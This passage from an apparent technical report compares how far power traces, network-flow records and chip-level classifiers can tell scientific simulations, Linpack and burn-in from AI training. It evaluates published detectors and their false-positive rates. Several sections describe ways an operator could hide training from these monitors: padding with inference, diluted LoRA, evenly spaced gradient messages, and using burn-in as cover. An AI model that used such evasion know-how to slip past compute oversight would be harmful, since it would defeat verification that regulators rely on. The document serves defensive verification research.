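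It is less clear whether the rhythm would show in a power trace. On Aurora, the programs start preparing the next panel before the current update has finished, and they copy data between CPU and GPU while the GPU is computing. Both measures are meant to keep the GPUs busy, which should make any dips between steps shallower. Goto and colleagues report times and speeds for each phase but not power.

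### What else separates the benchmark from training

The clearest difference from training within a single step is that Linpack has no optimiser update. No part of the factorisation rewrites all of a chip's working memory with so little arithmetic. Refinement also does little arithmetic per byte it reads, but it happens only once, at the end.

A short recording can miss this difference. Gargiulo and Kulp set up their training runs so that each five-second trace contained at least one complete update. If a developer accumulates gradients over many passes, updates may be more than five seconds apart, and a random five-second sample may contain only forward and backward passes. Those passes consist mainly of low-precision matrix multiplication, as does any five-second sample from the plateau of HPL-MxP. To be sure of capturing an update, the monitor would have to record for longer than the interval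 between updates, which is not known in advance.

The amount of memory in use is a weak clue. Engineers choose the matrix size N to fill the available memory, and the factors L and U overwrite the matrix, so a program that keeps the matrix on the GPU uses a nearly constant amount throughout the run. Developers also fill most of the memory when they train large models, and common training software keeps freed memory for reuse, so NVML may report steady memory use for both. Traffic between the GPU and its host could be more useful on machines like Aurora, where panels travel to the CPU and back at every step, though training that keeps part of its data outside the GPU would also produce heavy traffic.

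Duration separates record-setting benchmark runs from the training runs that regulators worry about. At the speed of Aurora's mixed-precision run, 10^26 FLOP would take 99 days, compared with three hours for the benchmark. But duration doesn't separate benchmark runs from modest training jobs, many of which also finish in a few hours. A benchmarking session can also include many runs, because teams tuning Linpack try different values of N and N_B and different chip layouts. A day of these trials would appear to a monitor as a long series of busy periods of varying length.

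Scheduling helps most with the largest runs, which take nearly a whole machine and need arranging in advance. Goto and colleagues had limited windows on Aurora, where engineers test the network for slow nodes and unstable links before large jobs. They report three campaigns, in November 2023, May 2024 and November 2024, and no full-system submissions since, because Argonne gave the machine over to scientific projects. A centre could easily notify a monitor of three events in a year. The operator can also state the matrix size N beforehand. Since the machine's speed is roughly known, the monitor can then predict when the run should end, and a job still running a day after that time would need another explanation.

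### Stress tests and burn-in

Engineers who have built or repaired a GPU cluster often do a burn-in, loading it heavily for hours or days before they hand it to users, because weak parts tend to fail early. They can run Linpack over and over for this, but many stress programs are simpler. A typical one fills part of the memory with matrices, multiplies them repeatedly and compares the results to catch errors. It needs no network or input data, and its results have no other use.

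Such a loop lacks the features that distinguish Linpack from training. The matrices stay the same size, so every cycle takes the same time, and the loop runs for as long as the engineer chooses. The engineer can often choose the number format too, and a test meant for the tensor cores will probably use FP16 or BF16. Comparing the results reads a lot of memory but involves little arithmetic, so it may cause a regular dip in power like the one during an optimiser update. Some tests also switch the load on and off to check that the power supply can cope with the swings in demand that training causes.

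Two other features still point away from training. A loop without a comparison step produces an almost flat trace at high power, whereas a large training run pauses to exchange gradients. Chips that run the loop separately also need not stay synchronized. Neither clue helps much with a short trace from one chip, since training on a single chip has no exchange either, and neither helps with a test that also loads the network.

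Burn-in also leaves less of a record than a TOP500 entry. It appears on no public list and produces no scientific result to inspect. The scheduler may mark the machines as under maintenance, but the operator controls the scheduler. Burn-in is therefore a convenient cover for hidden training, especially on a new cluster, where an inspector would expect several days of heavy load. Exempting all declared burn-in would also protect developers who lie about it. A time limit would narrow the exemption, but it would have to be long enough for clusters that need repeated repairs.

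## Do simulations communicate between chips the way training does?

Large simulations and large training runs can send similar amounts of data between chips, but in training each chip sends gigabytes once per step, while most simulations send kilobytes or megabytes many times a second. A monitor with records from the whole network could probably use this difference to tell them apart, but one that read a single server's traffic once a second would miss most of it. The evidence on simulations is mainly message sizes calculated from the grid, the number format and the number of chips, and recordings of real codes could differ.

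### Traffic in a large training run

Developers usually split a large model across chips in several ways at once, and *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes three. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix multiplications among chips, which needs so much traffic that developers typically keep it inside one server, on direct links such as Nvidia's NVLink. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, which pass activations forward and gradients back. Data parallelism gives copies of the model different examples, so their gradients have to be summed.

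The gradient sum is the largest transfer between servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates its size for Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. Each copy of the model occupied 128 H100s. At two bytes per parameter, a copy has to send about 810 gigabytes per step, or about 6.3 gigabytes per chip, and receive as much back. A step took 6.2 seconds, longer than the roughly one second that Kimpson and colleagues assume, so each copy averaged 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pipeline transfer is much smaller, at 268 megabytes for one sequence of 8,192 tokens (pieces of text) with 16,384 two-byte values per token.

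These gradient figures are minimums, because Scher and Thiergart assume that a central server does the summing. The chips often form a ring instead. In the first half, called reduce-scatter, they pass partial sums around the ring until each chip holds the finished total for one slice of the gradient. In the second half, called all-gather, they pass the finished slices around. With n copies of the model, each chip sends 2(n − 1)/n times its share of the gradient, nearly twice the minimum when n is large. Each chip sends to only one partner and receives from only one other, so the number of partners is a poor marker of training.

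### Boundary layers

A grid-based simulation gives each chip a block of cells. Cells at the edge of a block need values from cells on another chip, so neighbouring chips regularly swap their outermost layers. *Co-Design and Evaluation of a CPU-Free MPI GPU Communication Abstraction and Implementation* (2026) describes the usual sequence: the GPU packs the layer into one stretch of memory, the CPU waits for the packing to finish and starts the transfer, and the receiving GPU unpacks the data. The paper proposes queuing the whole sequence on the GPU in advance, so that the CPU waits only once, at the end. If simulations adopt this method, a monitor that watches the CPU's communication calls will miss most of the exchange.

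Suppose each chip in a climate model holds 128 by 128 columns of air with 100 levels, and the equations need a boundary two cells wide. The boundary data for one side of the block is 128 × 2 × 100 × 8 bytes, or 205 kilobytes, for each variable in FP64. A message that packs ten variables is about 2 megabytes. The chip sends such messages to four neighbours, plus small ones for the corners, at least once per time step. An ocean model may also solve for the height of the sea surface, which has only one level. The boundary data for one side is then 2 kilobytes, but the solver exchanges it many times per time step.

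The size of these messages depends on how many chips the scientist uses. If a lattice physicist spreads the same four-dimensional lattice over sixteen times as many chips, each block shrinks to a sixteenth of its volume, but each face shrinks only to an eighth of its area. The messages get smaller but take up a larger share of the work. In data-parallel training, by contrast, adding more copies of the model leaves each chip's share of the gradient unchanged.

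### Transposes for Fourier transforms

Some weather models represent the atmosphere as a sum of waves and convert between waves and grid points at every time step. The conversion uses Fourier transforms, which molecular dynamics codes also use to compute long-range forces. A Fourier transform along one axis needs every value on that axis, so the chips have to rearrange the data whenever the code moves to the next axis. In this rearrangement, called a transpose, every chip in a group sends a different piece of its data to every other chip in the group.

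Three-dimensional Fourier transforms commonly arrange chips in a square and transpose data along its rows, then its columns. A grid of 1,024³ FP64 values occupies 8.6 gigabytes. On 256 chips, each chip holds 34 megabytes and divides them into 16 pieces of 2.1 megabytes. On 4,096 chips, each holds 2.1 megabytes and divides them into 64 pieces of 33 kilobytes. Quadrupling the number of chips cuts the message size by a factor of eight. *Efficient and Eventually Consistent Collective Operations* (2022) gives 6 to 24 kilobytes for the all-to-all messages of a small Fourier-transform test program, close to the 33 kilobytes calculated for 4,096 chips.

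Molecular dynamics uses much smaller grids. A grid of 128³ FP32 values takes 8.4 megabytes, so on 16 chips the pieces are only 131 kilobytes. But the code needs about four transposes per time step, and a fast simulation runs hundreds of steps a second. Many users avoid this traffic by giving the whole long-range calculation to one chip, which collects atom positions from the other chips and returns forces.

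### Dot products

The solvers in lattice codes and many climate codes compute a few dot products in each iteration. These determine how far to adjust the estimate and whether to stop. Each chip computes its part of each dot product, and an all-reduce adds the parts together.

A lattice solver computes dot products with all-reduce, the same operation that sums gradients in training, but each call usually carries 8 or 16 bytes. A monitor that counted all-reduce calls would rank the solver far above any training run. It would also have to record message sizes, which affect the route the data takes. *Efficient and Eventually Consistent Collective Operations* compared ring all-reduce with standard libraries on 32 Intel nodes. The libraries were faster up to about 1 megabyte, the ring was faster from about 2 megabytes, and at 67 megabytes the ring was about twice as fast. A well-tuned program would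 therefore sum gradients in a ring and use a faster method for dot products.

### A model and a lattice on 512 chips

A cluster of 512 A100s could train a model with 70 billion parameters as eight copies, each spread across 64 chips. Each copy has 140 gigabytes of gradients, so each chip sends at least 2.2 gigabytes per step, or 2.2 gigabytes per second if a step takes one second.

A lattice calculation on the same chips could use 128 sites along each axis of space and 256 along the time axis. Each chip holds a block of 32⁴ sites with eight faces, and each face has 32³ = 32,768 sites. The Wilson operator needs only 12 numbers per site from a neighbouring chip, because a standard simplification halves the 24 numbers stored at each site. In FP32, each face takes 1.57 megabytes, and all eight take 12.6 megabytes.

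The operator reads or writes 1,440 bytes per site in FP32, or 1.5 gigabytes for the block. The A100's memory could move that in just under a millisecond. A real solver also updates its vectors and waits for the network, so suppose it applies the operator at a quarter of the rate this allows, about 260 times a second.

| Per chip | Training | Lattice solver |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent per exchange | At least 2.2 GB | 12.6 MB |
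| Exchanges per second | 1 | About 260 |
| Average traffic sent | At least 2.2 GB/s | About 3.2 GB/s |

The lattice solver sends more data than the training run, although each exchange is about 170 times smaller. If the training step took 6.2 seconds, as it did for Llama, the training run's average traffic would fall to about 0.35 gigabytes a second, and the lattice solver would send nine times as much. A rule that treated heavy traffic between servers as a sign of training would therefore flag the lattice run before the training run.

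The size of each exchange is a better but imperfect clue. Training software normally splits the gradient into many messages, so a monitor should measure the whole burst and the quiet period after it. Some software also sends each layer's gradients while the chip is still computing the next layer's, which spreads the burst over the backward pass. A developer who wanted to hide a training run could send the 2.2 gigabytes as 170 evenly spaced messages to a fixed neighbour. Gradient exchange would then look a lot like boundary exchange, probably with a modest loss of speed.

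### The closest look-alikes

Fourier-transform codes resemble the training of mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. If the experts are on different chips, every such layer needs an all-to-all exchange in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. If each of 16 chips handles 4,096 tokens, each token is a vector of 4,096 two-byte values, and the router picks one expert per token, then each chip holds 34 megabytes and divides them into 16 pieces averaging 2.1 megabytes. These are the same sizes as for the 1,024³ transform on 256 chips.

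Mixture-of-experts training and Fourier-transform simulations both use all-to-all exchanges, but they differ in two ways. In training, the router chooses experts according to the text, so the pieces exchanged vary in size from batch to batch unless the software pads them, while the pieces of a transpose on a regular grid stay the same size. Training also sums gradients across chips at the end of each step, which a Fourier-transform code does not do. Inference with a mixture-of-experts model uses all-to-all exchanges without summing gradients, so a monitor that detected only the exchanges could not separate training, inference and simulation.

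At the other extreme, some jobs barely communicate between chips. Climate scientists run ensembles, which are dozens of copies of a simulation with slightly different starting conditions, and chemists screen thousands of molecules independently. AI researchers similarly train many small models with different settings to see which works best. These jobs produce too little network traffic to distinguish the scientific ones from the AI ones. Most alarms on the small training jobs would be for out-of-scope training anyway.

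Larger training runs can also cut their communication. Scher and Thiergart discuss methods that let each group of chips train alone for about 100 steps before sharing its changes to the model, and others that compress gradients about a hundredfold. If both methods worked together on a model of Llama's size, a group of 128 chips would send 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13 megabytes a second. A climate ensemble member that saved 8 gigabytes of output every ten minutes would send data at about the same rate. The training group also has to receive an update, but so do ensemble members in weather forecasting when the forecasting centre corrects them against new observations.

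This version of training is still partly hypothetical. In the tests that Scher and Thiergart cite, training alone for 500 steps worked well for a model with 150 million parameters, but doing so for 125 steps gave slightly worse results than ordinary training for a model with 1.1 billion. The compression result came from fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart multiply the two savings to get an estimate they call imprecise.

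### Recognising the pattern from network records

Network switches can record each flow's start time, source, destination, size and duration without recording its contents. Jiang and colleagues use such records to reconstruct training jobs on a cloud platform, to help its engineers find faults. Their method first groups chips that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy the same set of servers. For each pair of chips, it uses changes in the intervals between flows to mark the boundaries between steps. It labels a pair as pipeline parallelism if the pair's flows within a step usually have a single size, and as data parallelism otherwise. Finally, it relabels pairs that lie within a connected group of data-parallel chips.

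With one minute of records, the method correctly identified every job and its type of parallelism in the evaluation. But the platform hosts language-model training, so the method doesn't need to distinguish training from other work. It relies on fixed communication partners and regular cycles, which a lattice solver also has. It would probably label a pair of neighbouring chips that swap faces of one size as pipeline parallelism. If some pairs also carried dot products, they would show two message sizes. The method might then label those pairs as data parallelism, and its last stage could extend that label to the rest of the job. The simulation would then be labelled a training run.

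Someone could adapt the same records to the harder task by looking at which chips exchange data. In a lattice code, these chips form a four-dimensional grid. In a transpose, they form groups in which every chip exchanges data with every other, and in a ring all-reduce they form closed loops. Combined with the size and timing of bursts, these patterns should separate ordinary training from most ordinary simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest something close to this, listing data-movement patterns and cluster architecture among the possible ways to classify non-AI work. Architecture seems the weaker of the two, because a network that links each chip only to its neighbours suits both grid codes and ring all-reduce, and Google trains models on AI chips connected this way.

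### What the feasibility ratings cover

Scher and Thiergart rate several high-level measurements for telling training from inference. They rate traffic between servers "High", with less than a year to implement it. They rate traffic within servers "Medium" and note that it may not be a useful differentiator, since both training and inference split models over the chips in a server. They rate the number of chips in a job "Low", because a state could divide one large job into many small ones.

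"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical hurdle. It doesn't cover error rates, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings, which also assume strong political will. More importantly for scientists, the rating rests on the contrast between training and inference. They estimate that a group of 128 chips needs 85 kilobytes a second to receive text for inference and 131 gigabytes a second to exchange gradients in training, about 1.5 million times as much. In the lattice example, a quarter of the machine, 128 chips, would send about 52 gigabytes a second to the rest, which is far closer to the figure for training than to the one for inference.

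Scher and Thiergart would also use this gap mainly to restrict traffic rather than to classify it. Their illustrative limit is 1 megabit a second between groups of 128 chips, with cameras and inspections to check the cabling. In the lattice run, each application of the operator moves about 200 megabytes out of the group, which would take 27 minutes at that speed instead of a few milliseconds. The limit would not cause a false alarm, but it would make the simulation impossible. Ensembles whose members fit within one group could continue, although they would have to save their results during the occasional periods of fast traffic that Scher and Thiergart propose for loading models. A computing centre that runs simulations across more than 128 chips could not accept this limit, so it would need a classifier that tells simulations from training.

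### What one server shows

In the 512-chip example, a server with eight chips sends 17.5 gigabytes to other servers in every training step, since each chip's counterparts in the other copies of the model are on other servers. For the lattice run, suppose the server's chips form a block two chips wide along each axis of space. Each chip then sends three of its eight faces to chips in the same server and five to other servers, so the server sends out 63 megabytes per application of the operator, or about 16 gigabytes a second. A counter that recorded bytes sent each second would show roughly the same steady level for both runs. Readings a hundred times a second could reveal the training run's bursts, unless the software spread them out.

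More frequent readings would not identify a server's communication partners. With readings from only one server, a verifier cannot tell whether outgoing data travels around a ring or to neighbours on a grid, or whether other servers pause at the same moment. The verifier also cannot tell whether the server's eight chips belong to a job of 64 chips or 16,384, which matters for any rule based on a compute threshold.

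Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier detected four disguised forms of multi-chip training 99.6 to 100% of the time, and they credit this partly to the patterns of all-gather and reduce-scatter on NVLink. But their nine counters do not include NVLink traffic, so the classifier could only have picked up these patterns indirectly, for example through dips in power while chips waited. A simulation that pauses to exchange boundaries may also produce dips, and detection rates for training do not measure how often these would cause false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari suggest adding the NVLink counter from Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager, which would measure how much data moves inside the server but not which operation moved it.

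Switch records, by contrast, miss traffic that stays inside a server, because it never reaches a switch. Jiang and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that groups of chips spread over the same servers belong to one job, which works only for jobs that use more than one server. If a lattice calculation and a training run each fit in one server, neither would send traffic over the network. Detecting their traffic would take a sensor or counter inside the server. A network tap could read the data itself, but Baker and colleagues list checking that data against a claimed workload as an open research problem.

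## What error rates have chip-level detectors shown on non-AI work?

In the largest test so far, a detector that read a chip's basic counters misclassified 3.06% of 30-second windows of non-training work as training. Most of that work was AI inference, and none of the three main studies, all from 2026, reports a separate false-positive rate for simulations. All three used single chips or single servers. They represented scientific computing mostly with short test codes, so a detector that did well on those could still misclassify a climate model.

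### Earlier classifiers

Computing centres tried to recognise programs from hardware readings before regulators took an interest. Copos and Peisert (2020) used power draw to identify activity on scientific machines. Tang and colleagues (2022) set up the MIT Supercloud workload classification challenge, partly to help operators notice when a program and its hardware were badly matched. Weakley and colleagues (2025) used telemetry to separate machine learning from other supercomputer work. Rahman and Tajdari credit Tang's and Weakley's teams with showing that machine learning can be told apart from other computing when nobody disguises it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, says that the power-based studies assumed an honest operator.

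Other groups tried to detect unauthorised programs. Gangwal and colleagues (2019) used hardware counters to find covert cryptocurrency mining. *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines* (2020) presented a classifier that separates illicit programs from authorised ones on GPU supercomputers. Such a detector is meant to flag unauthorised jobs, so an authorised simulation and an authorised training run should both pass. Its error rate therefore doesn't measure how often simulations are mistaken for training.

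### Nine counters read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, like the other two in this section, first separates AI from everything else and then separates training from inference. A simulation raises an alarm only if the first stage classifies it as AI and the second classifies it as training. In this classifier, the first stage relies heavily on levels, such as how much memory a program fills and how much power it draws. The second uses changes over time instead, such as regular rhythms. The first stage would probably rule out a typical VASP job, which fills little memory. A Linpack run that fills the memory and draws full power would be more likely to reach the second stage.

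The 1,404 runs fall into these classes:

| Class | Runs |
|---|---|
| Training, undisguised | 446 |
| Training, disguised as something else | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Scientific programs | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 |
| Idle GPU | 34 |
| Other non-AI work | 14 |

The paper names only two of the scientific programs, the n-body simulation and the fast Fourier transform mentioned earlier. The number of others is unclear, because the text gives 19 distinct non-AI programs, a table gives 16, and neither number is consistent with the stated total of 162 programs across all classes.

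On 30-second windows, the classifier had an accuracy of 98.2%, a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. The false-positive rate covers all 537 non-training runs, and the paper does not break it down by class. If each run contributed about the same number of windows, the false positives would equal about 16 runs' worth of windows. The false-positive rate for scientific programs could then range from zero, if all the false positives came from inference runs, to 25%, if they all came from scientific programs.

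The figure also doesn't show how the errors are spread over time. A new window starts every 15 seconds, so an hour-long job has 239 of them. If the errors were spread evenly, every such job would have about seven false windows. But the rate would be the same if the classifier got 32 out of 33 jobs entirely right and flagged every window of the other. A monitor could deal with scattered errors by waiting for several flagged windows in a row, but that would not help a scientist whose whole job was flagged.

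Accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds or longer. Longer windows should average out random noise, so the small improvement suggests that the errors cluster in particular programs, though Rahman and Tajdari did not test this directly.

The headline test also may not show how the classifier treats a program it has never encountered. The researchers divided the recordings into five parts and tested the classifier on each part after fitting it to the other four. They kept all windows from one run together, but different runs of the same program could fall on both sides of the split. The classifier may therefore have learned from one run of a Fourier transform before judging another, whereas real centres will often run code that no one has recorded.

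When the detector was tested on each program after being trained on the others, its accuracy on undisguised work averaged 97.6%. That is the more relevant figure for a scientist with an unusual code, although it again mixes training, inference and non-AI programs. With about 90 undisguised programs, an average error of 2.4% could mean a few mistakes on many of them or the complete misclassification of two.

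Unfamiliar hardware caused less trouble when the classifier had been fitted to a range of chips. The researchers left out each of nine GPU models in turn, fitted the classifier to the other eight, and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, where it was 99.8% in the paper's table and 99.4% in its text. However, the classifier had been fitted to many of the same programs running on the other GPUs. A classifier fitted to a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

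No run used more than one server, so the results do not cover the communication between servers that large simulations and large training runs both need. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this limit and note that real data centres run a wider range of programs. They mention multi-user inference, data processing and predictive analytics as gaps, but not full simulation codes, which the 65 runs of small scientific programs hardly cover.

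Rahman has since proposed a follow-up project, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, on Manifund, a site where donors fund research. It aims to catch operators who forge telemetry, using equipment that includes six Nvidia RTX 3090 GPUs, microphones, a thermal camera, magnetic sensors and a current probe. The extra sensors could also help separate simulations from training, but only if the new recordings include simulations.

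### Short kernels on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp identified training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from a probe's readings of electrical current. Of their 930 undisguised recordings, 510 show training, 170 inference and 250 non-AI work. Labeling every recording as training would have been 55% accurate.

Apart from the idle GPU, the non-AI workloads are 24 kernels (small programs that repeat a single operation), each recorded ten times. Some perform operations common in simulations, including two kinds of Fourier transform and multiplying a vector by a sparse matrix (one whose entries are mostly zero). Others sort numbers, copy memory or generate random values. A few are building blocks of neural networks, such as convolution. None is a molecular dynamics code, climate model or Linpack run.

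The dense matrix kernels come closest to the hard cases from earlier sections. They include products in FP16, BF16 and 8-bit integers, much like the stress tests that engineers use for burn-in. The paper gives only overall results, with no separate error rate for these kernels. Its unrounded accuracy is 96.6%, which means about 32 of the 930 recordings were misclassified. The false-positive rate on non-AI work could be anywhere from zero to 13% per five-second recording, depending on how many of those 32 were non-AI recordings classified as training.

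These results also depend on whether the classifier had trained on other recordings of the same kernel. The researchers grouped their folds by language model, so the classifier was never tested on a model it had trained on. The paper does not explain how they assigned the kernels, which belong to no language model, to folds. If they treated each kernel type as a group, the classifier was tested on kernels it had not trained on, and the 97% is some evidence of how it would perform on new non-AI work. If they spread the ten recordings of each kernel across the folds, the classifier had usually trained on several nearly identical recordings, and the test was much easier.

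Even a strict split would leave out the phase changes of real applications. Each kernel ran in a loop for the whole recording, so its power pattern probably changed little from one second to the next. Molecular dynamics programs and LSMS move between phases, as training does, so a whole application could resemble training more than any of its kernels does.

### Just under an hour of non-AI work

Kimpson used a similar probe on an H200 but recorded continuously, so he could count alarms per hour. He fitted a two-stage classifier of the same design to training, inference and non-AI work on that chip. The non-AI work was dense matrix multiplication, programs limited by memory speed, and decoys with a regular rhythm. An alarm began when the classifier flagged at least three of five consecutive windows. On the day reserved for testing, the classifier raised no alarms in 0.95 hours of non-AI work.

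The second stage offered almost no protection against false alarms on these programs. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from separate recordings of idle time and text generation, and 98.8% of those windows scored exactly zero, so the threshold was also zero. If the first stage classified a window as AI, the second stage flagged it when even one of its 500 decision trees voted for training. The lack of alarms must therefore mean that the first stage correctly identified the non-AI work nearly every time.

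It had an advantage, though, because the classifier had learned from other non-AI runs on the same chip, while a centre's users would bring programs it had not recorded. The classifier raised three alarms in 0.475 hours of text generation, or 6.3 an hour, and none in 8.35 hours of idle time. Idle GPUs are easy to classify, so a test that includes many hours of them can make the overall false-alarm rate look very low.

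### What a perfect score can establish

Suppose that a detector has a false-positive rate p for each scientific run and that the runs are independent. The chance that it makes no mistakes in n runs is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a perfect score would be surprising. Statisticians often draw the line at a 5% chance and solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to ln(20)/n, and ln(20) is almost exactly 3. So after n successes and no failures, the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

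Even if Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had judged all 65 scientific runs correctly, the upper limit on its false-positive rate for such runs would still be 3/65, or about 4.6%. A single mistake would raise the limit to about 7%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent scientific runs without an error.

Independence matters more than the number of recordings. Ten recordings of the same sorting kernel on the same chip are close to one observation repeated ten times. If the classifier errs on one of them, it will probably err on the others. Counting distinct programs gives a more cautious limit:

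| Study | Non-AI recordings | Limit if all were independent | Distinct programs | Limit if only the programs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, scientific work only | 65 | 4.6% | Not given | Unknown |
| Rahman and Tajdari, all non-AI work | 185 | 1.6% | 16 or 19 | 17% or 15% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 250 | 1.2% | 25 | 11% |
| Kimpson | 4 | 53% | At most 4 | At least 53% |

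These limits assume that the classifier made no errors on non-AI work. Where n is below 30, they come from the exact formula, because the rule of three overstates the limit for small samples. Only Kimpson reports no false alarms on non-AI work, and it counts alarms per hour, so its 53% limit refers to the share of runs that would trigger any alarm. The classifiers in the other two studies may have made errors on non-AI work, which would raise their limits. The last column also assumes that each program was new to the classifier, which was not generally true.

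The rule also works for events over time. With no alarms in 0.95 hours, the rate could still be as high as 3/0.95 = 3.2 alarms an hour, the limit Kimpson reports. At that rate, one chip running non-AI work all day would raise about 76 false alarms. The real rate may be far lower, but an hour of testing is too short to show that. The number of alarms across a whole centre would also depend on what its users run.

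### Hardening against disguise

An operator can disguise training by padding it with inference. Another method is to use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added parameters, and hide these updates among long stretches of inference. Researchers respond by hardening the classifier, adding recordings of disguised training to the examples it learns from. This improves detection, but it also teaches the classifier that readings resembling other work can come from training, so it may cause more false positives on innocent work.

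Kimpson provides the most direct test. He rebuilt two classifiers, one hardened and one not, from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to his own recordings of a small language model. He also fitted classifiers to recordings from his own chip. The table gives the share of five-second windows that each classifier labeled as training. The last column shows the hardest case, in which training ran alongside inference on the spare capacity.

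| Recordings the classifier learned from | Hardened | Text generation | Prompt processing | Training beside inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp's | No | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's | Yes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| New ones made to the same design | No | 0% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Kimpson's main set | No | 5.3% | Not reported | 100% |
| Kimpson's main set | Yes | 1.5% | 4% | 100% |

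In the first two rows, hardening raised detection of the hidden training from 0% to 100%, but the hardened classifier also flagged every window of ordinary prompt processing. Prompt processing can have almost the same arithmetic intensity as training. Text generation has a much lower arithmetic intensity and produced no false positives with either classifier.

But the other rows don't support a general rule that hardening raises false positives. In the main set, hardening reduced the rate on text generation from 5.3% to 1.5%, and the unhardened classifier in the third row flagged all prompt processing. Whether the classifier has been trained on the particular work it is judging seems to matter more. The main set included the language model that Kimpson tested, running both kinds of inference, so the fully fitted classifier had already been trained on that prompt processing as an example of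 work that isn't AI training, but it still flagged 4% of it.

This evidence is narrow. The prompt processing came from a single run of one model with 168 million parameters, so the 170 windows were far from independent. The rebuilt classifiers reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, compared with the published 97%, and may not behave exactly like the originals. None of the rows includes non-AI work. A dense-matrix chemistry code shares the property that probably caused the hardened classifier's errors, which is a reason to expect errors there too, but no one has measured them.

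Even Gargiulo and Kulp's hardened classifier detected diluted LoRA only 48 to 88% of the time when it had not been trained on that disguise, so they added a rescue rule that searches each recording labelled as inference for an optimiser update. The rule smooths the current over 20 milliseconds, finds the lowest point and compares it with the median. If the dip is deep enough and most of the signal around it lies below 10 kilohertz, the rule changes the label to training. With this rule, detection of diluted LoRA rose to 98% or more.

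The researchers chose the depth threshold so that the rule relabelled none of their inference or non-AI recordings, which guaranteed that it would add no false alarms on those recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested the rule on others, it raised the false-alarm rate, more so for the hardened classifier than for the unhardened one. The rule would apply to a simulation only if the first stage had already classified it as AI and the second as inference. In that case, a brief memory-limited phase between two stretches of heavy arithmetic might well look like an optimiser update. The looped kernels mostly lacked such phases, so they were a weak test of the rule.

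Rahman and Tajdari hardened their classifier over five rounds, each time devising new disguises and then retraining it. After each round, it detected every disguise it had been trained on. The tables for these rounds give detection rates but no false-positive rates, so they don't show whether hardening led to more false alarms. In the last round, the researchers also added more recordings of ordinary language-model inference, which may mean the classifier had begun to confuse inference with training.

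Their other results hint that fitting a classifier to disguised runs can also cause false positives. A classifier fitted to recordings from all nine GPU models made no errors on new, undisguised runs. The paper presents the 3.06% as a result on undisguised work too, but that test covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included nearly all of the disguised ones. Disguised runs are training, so they cannot themselves be false positives, but they could have made the classifier more likely to mistake honest inference and non-AI work for training. The two tests may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

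One disguise makes AI training look like Fourier transforms or cryptocurrency mining. The unhardened classifier caught it 18 to 27% of the time, and the hardened one caught it every time. The hardened classifier was trained on AI training runs that imitated Fourier transforms, and the 65 scientific runs included real ones. Comparing the two classifiers' results on those 65 runs would directly test whether hardening causes more false alarms on scientific work, and the recordings needed already exist.

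## Can a building's power meter tell a simulation from a training run?

A meter on a building's power supply can show a regular cycle in the load, but not which program causes it. On simulated data, the best-developed method detects at least 96% of large training runs, but it also raises alarms on other loads with a similar cycle. Some real simulation codes could produce such a cycle, but most published recordings of their power use are too coarse to show it.

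### Following a drifting cycle

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the power cycle of a large training run repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second (0.5 to 1.5 Hz). The frequency drifts because every chip waits for the slowest one, and an overheated chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for hours. In their simulations, a test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cycle but only 23% when the frequency typically drifted by 0.4 Hz.

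Their tracker, adapted from sonar and searches for gravitational waves, follows the cycle as it moves. It processes a five-minute recording in three steps:

1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, compute the spectrum, which gives the strength of the variation at each frequency, in 23 narrow bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. Divide the strength of each bin by the median bin in the same frame, and take the natural logarithm. Call the result L.
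3. Choose one bin in each frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score,

V = (1/N) × (sum of L along the path − number of bins the path moves),

where N is the number of frames. The penalty for moving lets the path follow a slow drift but discourages it from hopping between random peaks. The tracker raises an alarm if V exceeds the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate per window. In one example the threshold was about 0.91, so a path that stayed in one bin would need a typical strength of about 2.5 times the median. A recording of simulated inference scored 0.73.

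The tracker detected every training run when the wander was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% at the largest wander tested, 1.5 Hz. Of eight strategies for disguising training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid many runs. The strongest form hid 73% of five-minute windows, but in small-scale tests the developer needed 93% more computing to train the model equally well. Because the tracker tolerates wander, it would also follow a simulation whose cycle speeds up or slows down.

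Detection fell to about a third when the simulated meter took one reading a second instead of the required two, or averaged over a full second instead of half a second. Batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the power cycle in both training and simulations.

Two readings a second are enough only because of aliasing, in which a cycle too fast for the meter shows up at a lower frequency. A 1.3 Hz cycle appears at 0.7 Hz, where the tracker can still find it. But a simulation with a 2.7 Hz cycle, well outside the search band, would also appear at 0.7 Hz. Averaging each reading over half a second would only shrink its swing to about a fifth. A meter with an anti-aliasing filter would avoid these false alarms, but it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

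### The control test

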